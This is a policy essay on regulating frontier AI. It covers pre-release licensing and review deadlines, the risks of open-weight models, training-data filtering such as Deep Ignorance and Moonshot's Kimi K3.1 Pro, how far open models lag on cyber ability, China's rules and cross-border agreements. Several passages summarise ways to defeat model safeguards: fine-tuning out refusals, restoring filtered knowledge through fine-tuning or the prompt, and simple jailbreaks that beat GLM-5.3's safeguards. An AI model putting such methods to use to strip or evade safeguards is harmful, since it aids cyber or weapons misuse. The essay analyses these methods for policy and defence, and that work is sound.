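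Anthropic believes government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Dario Amodei's November proposal would also let the government block training. The American AI Security Act would do less than Amodei wants, but it would make NSA testing compulsory, whereas Executive Order 14409 leaves developers a choice. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, similarly argues for keeping the order's structure and making it mandatory.

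Critics who warn of regulatory capture say large companies support such rules because they can afford to comply and newcomers can't. A compute threshold partly addresses this, since the duties would fall first on the companies asking for them. But a newcomer that reached the threshold would go through its first review when its competitors already had years of practice and contacts in the agency. Choosing trusted partners raises the same problem. About 200 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had early access to Mythos in June, while their smaller competitors had to wait.

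The more practical objection is delay. The 90-day review in the December 2024 bill would use up nearly all of a developer's three-month lead. If every American developer had to wait equally long, their ranking would hardly change, but foreign developers would not have to wait. The developer could also keep using the model internally during the review, so the delay would mostly affect the public.

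Licensing may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed time and then go to court to keep a film off the screen. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but advises building these protections into any licensing system anyway. The FRONTIER Act meets the requirement for a quick decision reasonably well, but it doesn't make the government go to court. The developer has to bring the case, and can do so only after a final order.

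The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, adds that a review with a deadline binds only if the reviewer has the capacity to carry it out. Suppose ten developers each submit four models a year, each review takes 90 days, and the reviewing office has 50 specialists, the number the 2024 bill would have let its office hire on special terms. About ten reviews would be under way at any time, with five specialists on each. If the number of models doubled, each review would have two or three specialists.

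The default outcome when a review's deadline passes matters more than the length of the review. If the model may then go on sale, an overworked office approves it by doing nothing. If the model must wait until the office has finished, understaffing can block it without anyone deciding to ban it, and a hostile administration could block it deliberately by leaving posts empty. A law could let the office extend a review once, for a stated reason, and require a judge's approval for any further extension. This would slow the government somewhat, but it would stop either side from getting its way through delay.

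## Can the duties work when models are published or built abroad?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, protecting them from theft serves no purpose, and anyone can run the model without the safeguards on the developer's servers. Only safeguards built into the weights remain, and those tested so far are weak against a determined user. The best open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which American law largely cannot reach. These models trail the best closed models by roughly three to seven months, so safeguards and security on a closed model can delay the spread of many abilities by about that long.

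### What publication changes

Users can download an open-weight model and run their own copies, so the developer can't filter their requests, close their accounts or take the model back. Users can also train out the model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A licence can forbid misuse, but it is hard to enforce. Meta's licence banned military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

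A developer that plans to publish a model can still notify government of the training run. Protecting the weights from theft also matters until they are published. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days Moonshot could still have corrected or withdrawn the model, but only if nobody had copied the weights.

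Few people can run a published model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. It has nearly 3 trillion weights, which at one byte each would need five standard servers of eight H100 chips. Those 40 chips would cost $1.2 million to buy at the 2024 price, or $120 an hour to rent at $3 a chip. Most people will instead pay a company that hosts the model, and a host can run classifiers and check accounts as the developer of a closed model does. A law requiring hosts to do this would stop many casual misusers. It would not stop a group willing to rent its own chips for $120 an hour, unless the owner of the chips also had to vet its customers.

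Open models also have advantages. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, lists several. Users can keep their data on their own machines, nobody can change or withdraw the model they depend on, and researchers can study the weights directly. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June, but they would have kept it if it had been an open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. That model is far too small to be a concern, so a rule for the largest models need not affect it.

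### How the rules treat publication

Under the tiered licences in the senators' 2024 framework, whose text is in AGORA, officials would have decided before release whether a developer could publish a model. This is the right time to decide, since nobody can undo publication. But for an open release, evaluators would have had to disregard any safeguards running on the company's servers and test a copy of the model with its refusals trained out. A developer might then get a licence to offer a model to vetted customers but not to publish it.

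A licence is also based on what people could do with the model when it was tested. If somebody later finds a better way to fine-tune it, the licensing office cannot tighten the terms on copies that thousands of people already hold.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would not require developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Its security provision covers only "nonpublic" weights, so the duty to protect them would end at publication. The bill lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", provided the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had first sold access to a model and then decided to publish it would therefore have to post a new report with the results of its risk assessments. However, it could post the report at the same time as the weights, which would leave outsiders no time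 to object. An emergency order issued afterwards would bind the developer but would not affect copies that others had already downloaded.

The EU AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the model. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model, because monitoring is difficult after publication.

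The compute thresholds may matter more than any of these provisions. Epoch AI estimates that eight leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations. All eight are below the European threshold and below a fifteenth of the American one. The largest of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, scored about the same on Epoch AI's general index as xAI's Grok 4, a closed model released six months earlier that took roughly 86 times as much compute, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative. Of the two, only Grok 4 is a frontier model under the American definitions.

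Newer open models are larger, but many still use only a small part of their weights at a time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, as the best American open-weight model and lists it as having 1.1 trillion weights, 55 billion of them active for each token. Ergo's pre-training would have to cover about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly nine times as many as in the earlier example of a model just over that threshold. Ergo is therefore probably exempt from the American rules, even though Amazon easily meets their financial tests.

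### Safeguards inside the weights

The most promising safeguard for an open model is to remove dangerous material from its training data. An attacker would then have to collect the material and train the model on it, which is harder than training the model to stop refusing requests.

The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and other groups. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats filtered out. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected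 by existing methods.

The attack was small by the standards of a serious adversary, though. By the usual formula (6 × weights × training tokens), it took 6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 can do in under nine hours. On a model with a trillion weights, the same attack would take about 1,250 chip-hours, or less than $4,000 at $3 an hour. The attacker would also need 300 million tokens of the right text, which may be harder to get than the chips. *Deep Ignorance* also found an easier way round the filter. The model could use the missing information when it was put into the prompt, as a search tool might do.

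Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 with more modest results. After it filtered out material on weapons of mass destruction, a model's score on questions about them fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so Anthropic could fairly call this a one-third reduction in what the model knew.

Filtering training data makes a model less useful to legitimate users such as vaccine researchers, who need much of the biology that is removed. A developer could publish the filtered model and train a separate copy on the missing material for vetted researchers. That copy would need the full protection of a closed model.

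Researchers have also tried to make the weights resist fine-tuning. One method, published in 2024, withstood thousands of steps of hostile training in its inventors' tests. Another team broke it within months by changing details of the attack.

A developer can at least test how dangerous a model could be made before releasing it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that they were still weaker than o3, which it already sold. Testing alone protects nobody, but a licence for open release would have to require tests of this kind.

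### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the open release would not advance what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The new model still gained 48 percentage points over K3, compared with the 57 it would have gained without the cut, so about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking reached the public.

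The case provides little evidence about filtering from the start of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. It probably retained anything K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Making a model better at programming will therefore make it better at hacking too.

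Tests by AISI suggest that the model was still dangerous even with the cut. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. The Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5, among other models, in June, and less than five months later anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

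Moonshot still deserves some credit for accepting a lower score than a competitor. By its own count, its release scored below its rival DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the tasks. No law that covers weapons or hacking required Moonshot to accept this, and the next developer may not do the same.

### How far behind open models are

Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

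Other measures give longer lags, especially for hacking. Barry looked at GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October. AISI tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in July. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it matched one nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer simulations.

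| Source | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures compare models that the public can use. Companies may have had equally strong models in private for some time, so the lag behind their best internal models is longer. No comparable figure exists for biological weapons, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

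A safeguard on a closed model is useful for roughly as long as open models lag behind that model. Anthropic released Fable 5, with its strict classifiers, on 9 June. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it in general ability by 4 November, 148 days later. From then on, people blocked by the classifiers could use an open model of similar strength instead.

Good open models also make it even more important to secure a model before its release. In the earlier example, a limit on outgoing data stretched a theft to 100 days. A thief who started on the day of release would finish at about the time an open model caught up, and would gain almost nothing. But if the thief started two months earlier, while only the company's staff were using the model, the theft would end 40 days after release, when the model was still ahead of any open one. Measures against distillation may matter too, if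 copying closed models' answers helps open developers catch up faster.

Open models can also make attacks cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker with $85 could run it 71 times.

### Whether the delay helps defenders

Supporters of the duties argue that a delay of a few months is worth having because defenders can use the time. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April for this reason. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the trusted organisations that received it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 64% to 100%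 of the time but never got past Claude's. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the American government's testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open model for hacking.

Once a flaw is found, somebody has to write the patch and every user has to install it, which can take years, as in the LastPass breach.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubted that the delay had mattered much. In early October he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become public in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely keeps to his view but says he is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" understates the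 disruption for anyone who had not expected it.

His better argument is that an attacker needs more than a flaw. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have had to lure people to the site before Firefox fixed the flaw. October's disclosures are also ambiguous evidence, because many may have come from defenders who found the flaws first. That would mean the preparation was working, though later than it should have been.

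The case for delay is weaker in biology, since vaccines take much longer than patches.

### What China requires of its developers

China regulates its AI developers. It is stricter than the United States in one respect, because it requires an official assessment before public launch. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the main rules up to mid-2026.

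| Instrument | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Binding | Registration and a security assessment before public launch |
| Basic security standard (April 2025) | Recommended | 31 kinds of risk, from training data to monitoring after launch |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (updated September 2025) | Guidance | Names weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and misuse of open-source models |
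| Emergency response guidelines (updated September 2025) | Guidance | Four levels of incident severity, monitoring of inputs and outputs |
| AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | Voluntary | 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promise tests before release |

The binding assessment applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. To pass, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A model could meet all these conditions and still help someone write an exploit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mostly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes. They recommend compulsory tests for catastrophic risk and a duty to maintain a frontier AI framework.

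China has a form of notice, but it comes at launch instead of before training. Its compulsory safeguards mainly address harms other than weaponisation, and none of these instruments appears to set a specific standard for protecting weights from theft. The Interim Measures cover services to the public in China, so they may not apply to a developer that only posts weights for foreigners to download.

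Concern about AI security appears to extend to China, whose national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A government-affiliated institute tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and judged two of them to be high-risk. One of its worries was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code.

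### Extending the duties across borders

Critics say that national duties burden domestic developers while foreign models spread. Amazon's Ergo was already 175 days behind the best closed models at its release. If Amazon had had to wait for the 90-day review in the senators' December 2024 bill, the gap would have been about 265 days. In the meantime, more American businesses would have come to depend on the Chinese model Kimi, which no American official had examined before its release.

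This is a strong objection to applying the safeguard duty only to open models and only in one country. It is weaker against the security duty, because an American company that prevents a theft keeps its lead over foreign rivals whether or not they protect their own weights. Notifying the government of training runs costs little, so requiring it gives foreign developers little advantage.

A government can extend its rules to foreign developers by making them a condition of doing business. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company with American customers. This would give American officials some power over Moonshot's apps and paid service. They could also forbid American cloud companies to host a model. But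 they have little control over a file that people can download from a server elsewhere, and a company with no American assets can ignore an American fine. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Chips offer another kind of leverage. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of training with Nvidia chips it was not allowed to have. If that is true, some chips are getting past export controls, but a leading Chinese developer still wants American chips. The United States could offer a legal supply to developers that accept outside testing. China might refuse on principle, and the offer loses value as Chinese chips improve.

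Agreements between governments would have the widest reach but have made the least progress. Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus in 2025 on when developers should publish advanced models. The Paris summit that February produced a declaration with 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign. The declaration endorsed open-source AI without treating the most advanced models separately. Governments have found it easier to cooperate on evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, which makes no policy recommendations, had an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, including China but not the United States.

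An agreement could start with a narrow promise that each government will test whether its own developers' most capable models can help with biological weapons before those developers publish the weights. Neither side would have to show the other an unreleased model. Cheating would also be easier to detect than under most arms agreements, because any government can download published weights and run the same tests, as AISI did with GLM-5.2. These tests would come too late to stop a release, but they would show whether the other government had kept its promise.
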